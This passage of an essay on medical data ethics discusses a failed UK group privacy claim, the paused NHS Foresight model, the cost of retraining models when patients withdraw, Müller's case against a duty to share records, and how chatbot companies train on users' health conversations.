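Prismall lost because he had sued on behalf of a group, which English law allows only if every member has the same interest in the claim. To avoid examining 1.6 million records, his lawyers had to rely on what every patient could claim, including someone whose record showed only a brief, unremarkable visit. The judges held that such a patient had no realistic prospect of winning, so neither did the group. A patient with a sensitive history might have had a stronger case alone, but few people would risk the legal costs. Patients therefore cannot count on the courts to compensate them, even when the regulator finds that pooled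 records were misused.

### Foresight

The dispute over Foresight began with patient records that the government had collected from general practices for research on COVID-19. HDR UK, a national research institute, runs the data centre that arranged the Foresight researchers' access. Its *CCU078*, an entry in a public register, gives the project's approval date as December 2023 and lists 29 datasets, including the GP records and data on mental health, talking therapies and maternity.

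The title in the register describes a model of patients' histories "across the COVID-19 pandemic", but the summary below it describes the goal as "a single model for all diseases in all individuals", which might identify people at risk of any illness and simulate clinical trials. Both descriptions were publicly available in the same entry a year before anybody objected.

The builders announced the national model in May 2025. NIHR Maudsley BRC (2025), one of the research centres involved, emphasised that the data and the model would stay under NHS control. The British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners objected that they had not known anyone was using the pandemic data to train an AI, according to Pulse's *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*. As controllers of their patients' records, GPs wanted to know whether this use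 went beyond what they had agreed to. RCGP (2025) reported on 4 June that the two bodies' joint IT committee had called for a pause and for NHS England to refer itself to the ICO. NHS England then paused the project (Digital Health, *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*).

medConfidential (2025) also complained to the ICO. Most of what is publicly known about the outcome comes from the same campaign group. medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, a 2026 article mainly about another project, says that HDR UK told the regulator that NHS England had made all the decisions and that Foresight was a COVID-19 project. NHS England accepted the second point, and the ICO accepted NHS England's view. It also found that HDR UK was not legally responsible for the data, so that part of the complaint failed. The regulator's own log, ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025), records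 that it withheld some of its correspondence with NHS England about the model, which makes this account hard to check.

In August 2026 the model's builders published a paper on it. In passages quoted by medConfidential, they reported training several versions, including one on the full dataset, and measuring how well these predicted "direct and indirect COVID-19 outcomes". When NHS England stopped their access, they had not yet asked to take any results out of the secure environment. They also wrote that the model's potential would depend on transparent governance, public engagement and testing in real clinics.

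medConfidential draws several criticisms from this paper, and they are not equally good. It asks what the 2025 publicity was based on if nobody outside the environment had seen a result, and says that the builders must produce checked results, admit that they had none or admit breaking the rules. There is another possibility, since the researchers had already tested the earlier version at two hospital trusts and could have based their hopes on that. Most of the announcement said only what the model "could" do. But NHS England's page went further, claiming that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits", and an unpublished test cannot demonstrate anything to the public.

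The group also argues that HDR UK controlled access to the data after all, because the paper gives an HDR UK address for interested researchers. This is weak evidence, because an organisation can handle requests without deciding them. The failure to seek independent advice is more troubling. After the pause, eight other projects using the pandemic data went to NHS England's advisory group, and by medConfidential's account most had to improve their applications first. Foresight's builders never applied, although the advisory group was an obvious place to show that Foresight was a COVID-19 project, if it was one.

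The builders tested the model's predictions about COVID-19, which supports their description of the project. The doctors were also right that a model of all diseases goes well beyond the pandemic. NHS England lists uses "beyond COVID-19-related research" as a future aim on its page, and the model could serve some of them with little or no retraining. Rules that limit data to one purpose work well for a study with a single question, but they leave it unclear whether researchers may use the data to build a model that can answer thousands of questions, as long as they ask it only the permitted ones.

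In 2026 the government issued a new direction that allows wider use of the pandemic GP data. The direction may remove the legal doubt for later projects, but GPs supplied the records under one promise and the government replaced it with another. Foresight was still on hold when medConfidential wrote about the August paper.

### Taking a record back

A patient who withdraws from a database can ask its holder to delete her record, but deleting it does not change a model already trained on it. Training on her record adjusted billions of parameters by tiny amounts, and training on later records adjusted them again, so nobody can isolate her record's effect and subtract it.

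The certain remedy is to retrain the model without her records. Training Epic's newest model took about 3.12 × 10²² calculations. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second would need about 22,000 hours, so 300 chips could finish in about three days. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, the bill would be around $65,000, not counting staff or failed attempts. That is too much to spend each time somebody withdraws, but a developer could easily afford it once or twice a year. Epic released models in February and August 2026, and could have left everyone who withdrew in between out of the August model.

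Developers can also plan ahead to reduce the retraining needed when a patient withdraws their data. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proposed dividing the data into separate groups, training a model on each and combining their predictions. With 20 groups, one patient's withdrawal would mean retraining only the model for that patient's group. But each model would learn from only a twentieth of the patients, so 200 known cases of a rare disease would be split into about ten per group.

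Retraining a model to remove a patient's data only works if someone can find her record. A coded record can be traced through its code, but a fully anonymous one cannot, so the strongest protection against identifying a patient also prevents her from withdrawing her data. Hospitals that have copies of the old model also need to stop using it before the retrained version helps. The European Health Data Space does not require developers to retrain models or replace old copies, since opting out does not affect projects that already have a permit.

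How much this matters depends on why she is withdrawing. If she fears that the model has memorised her record, tests like those on the American hospital models can show whether that is likely, and a model that passes them puts her at little risk. If she objects to the model's purpose, a low risk of disclosure does not address her objection. Her record contributes very little, as it would in any study of millions of people, but she has less reason to accept being told it is too late to withdraw when the developer could leave her out of the next version at no cost.

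### One model, many users

Patients usually consent to research for a particular purpose, such as finding out whether a drug damages kidneys, but a model trained on their records can be used for many purposes. Epic's newest model can predict how long a patient will stay in hospital and whether they will develop an alcohol problem or die within a year. When it compares an outpatient who dies within a year with one who does not, it gives the first a higher risk of death 92% of the time. Nagarathnam and colleagues suggest that doctors could use such predictions to offer care at home or to discuss a patient's wishes in good time. A life insurer could use the same prediction to raise a patient's premiums or refuse cover.

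An ethics committee that approves the training of a general model cannot weigh all its uses, because it does not know them. It would do better to approve training on condition that each new use also needs its approval, which is practical only while the model stays in a controlled environment. Foresight, for example, never left the NHS environment. Cosmos and its applications are open only to health systems that contribute records, under a council that those systems elect and patients have no vote in. This arrangement keeps insurers out for as long as the member systems want.

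Ownership matters more when the model is cheap to train and the records are hard to get. The estimate above puts the computing cost of Epic's model below what many hospitals pay one doctor in a year, but 172 million medical histories are scarce. Health systems are therefore in a strong position to demand something in return from a company that wants to train on their records, although they rarely seem to use it.

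Ballantyne and Schaefer's ban on patents would, on its own, hardly affect a company with a proprietary model. The company could keep the parameters secret, which it can do for longer than a patent lasts, and charge hospitals for each prediction. But Ballantyne and Schaefer would also ban commercialising the results, which would stop the company from selling predictions.

The rule against restricting publication is harder to apply to AI models. Researchers running a drug study can publish the finding and keep the records private. But when the result is a model, publishing it would let anyone search it for traces of the patients. A sensible version of the rule would require developers to publish how they built the model and how well it performed for different groups, and to give every qualified researcher access to the model in a secure environment.

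A ban on commercial use would also keep out products such as Transpara, if their makers trained them on public records without consent. Given the Swedish results, that would be a real loss, but a health service might build its own product. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that a model trained by Norway's public screening programme scored 0.925 on the usual measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect. Three commercial systems scored between 0.921 and 0.928 on Norwegian screening data. Somebody would still have to pay for a trial, regulatory approval and maintenance, which companies now fund in the hope of profit.

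The proposal is limited to public health systems, so it would not cover most of Cosmos. But its main idea applies well there too. A hospital that shares records without asking its patients should not let one company decide who may use what is learned from those records.

### Müller's case against a duty

Müller concludes that the usual arguments for a duty to share records almost never work for medical AI. He thinks the argument from rescue fails because the patient who shares her record doesn't do the rescuing herself; a doctor does it later, perhaps with help from a model that other people built.

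Müller's argument that sharing a record does not rescue anyone is unconvincing. A mechanic who checks an ambulance's brakes does not rescue anyone either, but he does wrong if he skips the check. Müller also argues, like Ploug, that citizens could help in other ways, but sharing a record does not stop them from doing so.

Müller also disputes the claim that the risks are low and the benefits high. The risks he lists include leaks and harm from finished models, which may give wrong advice, work badly for some ethnic groups or lead doctors to stop questioning them. He adds that governments may change, and that an authoritarian one could use a medical database, or a model trained on it, to identify people it dislikes.

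Several of these dangers are reasons to regulate models, not to withhold records. A woman who refuses to share her records is as likely as anyone to receive bad advice from the model, and if many people like her refuse, the advice they get may be worse. For this reason, some scholars have argued that under-represented groups have a special duty to share. Müller answers that models have many other sources of bias, such as miscoded diagnoses. That is true, but it is no reason to ignore the bias caused by missing records. A better objection is that such a duty demands most from people who may have the best grounds for mistrust.

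The worry about future governments is harder to dismiss because neither a security check nor an ethics committee can bind them. It is strongest against permanent central collections and much weaker against a model that a hospital deletes when the project ends.

Müller accepts that a project that met seven conditions could create a duty strong enough to override consent. The table shows whether the two largest projects meet those conditions.

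| Condition | Foresight | Epic's newest model |
|---|---|---|
| The data are hard to re-identify | No names, but linked histories of up to five years | No names, but histories linked across health systems |
| Security makes breaches improbable | Data and model stay in the NHS environment | Only contributing health systems have access |
| Developers use no unnecessary data | Doubtful, with 29 datasets listed | Doubtful, since a general model can use almost anything |
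| The model is unlikely to discriminate or endanger people | No published results to judge by | Results by age, but not for other groups of patients |
| Every citizen can benefit, without legal or economic barriers | Possible, if the whole NHS used it | No |
| Developers are open about the data and the project | In a public register, but doctors' leaders did not know | Methods and results published |
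| Nobody reuses the data for other purposes without consent | The point in dispute | No, the model is meant for many purposes |

Neither project passes, and a general model probably never could, because it is built for purposes that nobody has specified yet. A narrower model might pass. A public screening programme would come close if it trained software on its own mammograms, used the software for every woman it invited, and did nothing else with the images.

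Some of the conditions are too strict. If no economic barrier is acceptable, even a model that cost each patient £1 would fail. Müller also treats the list as all or nothing, although a patient may have a good reason to support a project that meets six of the seven conditions. The conditions are more persuasive as a test for using records without consent, where strictness is appropriate, than as a test for whether a patient ought to agree when asked.

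Müller proposes a civic responsibility instead of a duty. Citizens would discuss which AI projects deserve support, and people would then act according to their role. In a pandemic, a patient might share her record with a project that models infections and refuse one that she considers unimportant or dangerous. Researchers would decline to build harmful systems, and companies would respect the law and explain themselves. Patients would use dynamic or meta consent to ask questions, make choices and change their minds. Müller expects people to accept more responsibility for what goes wrong if they had a say at the start.

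This approach suits patients who care what their data is used for, and it corrects the tendency to discuss only what patients owe. But it leaves open the central question of whether a woman with nothing to hide fails in her responsibility if she can't be bothered to share her data with a project that citizens agree deserves support. If she does, her responsibility is much like the duty Müller rejects, and if she doesn't, free riding is as easy as before.

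Müller's proposal also places heavy demands on consent systems, since most of the Australians who were offered detailed choices never answered, and neither did most of Geneva's former inpatients. If a national model depended on patients taking part in a dialogue, it would learn mostly from people who enjoy dialogue. The right to withdraw consent means little once a model is trained, unless developers promise to retrain it. The proposal would work better if a citizens' jury held the discussion, the health service published the jury's verdict, and each patient kept a simple way to refuse.

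### Records in a chatbot

Many people now give their records to an AI company themselves. A patient may photograph her creatinine result and ask a chatbot whether to worry. The chatbot can answer without any change to the underlying model, but the company may keep the conversation and use it to train a later one.

The companies have set different terms, and have changed them. OpenAI has trained on ordinary ChatGPT conversations unless the user switched this off. In January 2026 it opened a separate health section and promised, in *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, not to train its main models on conversations there. Anthropic did not normally train on consumers' conversations until August 2025, when *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* asked users whether they would allow it. If they agreed, Anthropic would keep their conversations for up to five years instead of 30 days. Users who later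 changed their minds could not withdraw their conversations from models Anthropic had already trained. In its 2025 privacy notice for the Gemini app, Google told people not to enter confidential information that they would not want a human reviewer to see.

A patient using a chatbot has more choice in one way than a patient whose hospital contributes to Cosmos. She decides whether to upload the result and can look for the training setting. She also gets an answer at once. But if the setting was already on and she never saw it, it is doubtful that she gave informed consent to training.

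A patient who uploads her own record to an AI company has much less protection in other ways than one whose hospital shares it. The hospital removes her name first, but a photograph she takes of her record may show her name, address and date of birth. No ethics committee reviews what the company will do with it. US health privacy law does not normally cover a record once it is in a consumer app, and uploading a whole history will become easier when free transfers to apps begin in January 2027. The company can also change its terms, as Anthropic did.

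Even if patients have a duty to share their data for research, the argument that they have a duty to let a company train its AI on their conversations is weak. Other patients benefit only through a better product, which the company controls and may charge for. Outside researchers cannot use the conversations to find out, for example, whether a drug damages kidneys. A patient who switches training off therefore withholds very little from medicine, and she can still let her health service use any blood test she discussed with the AI.

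But she can make that choice only for herself. If her husband uploads her hospital letter to ask what it means, his settings determine whether the company may train on it.
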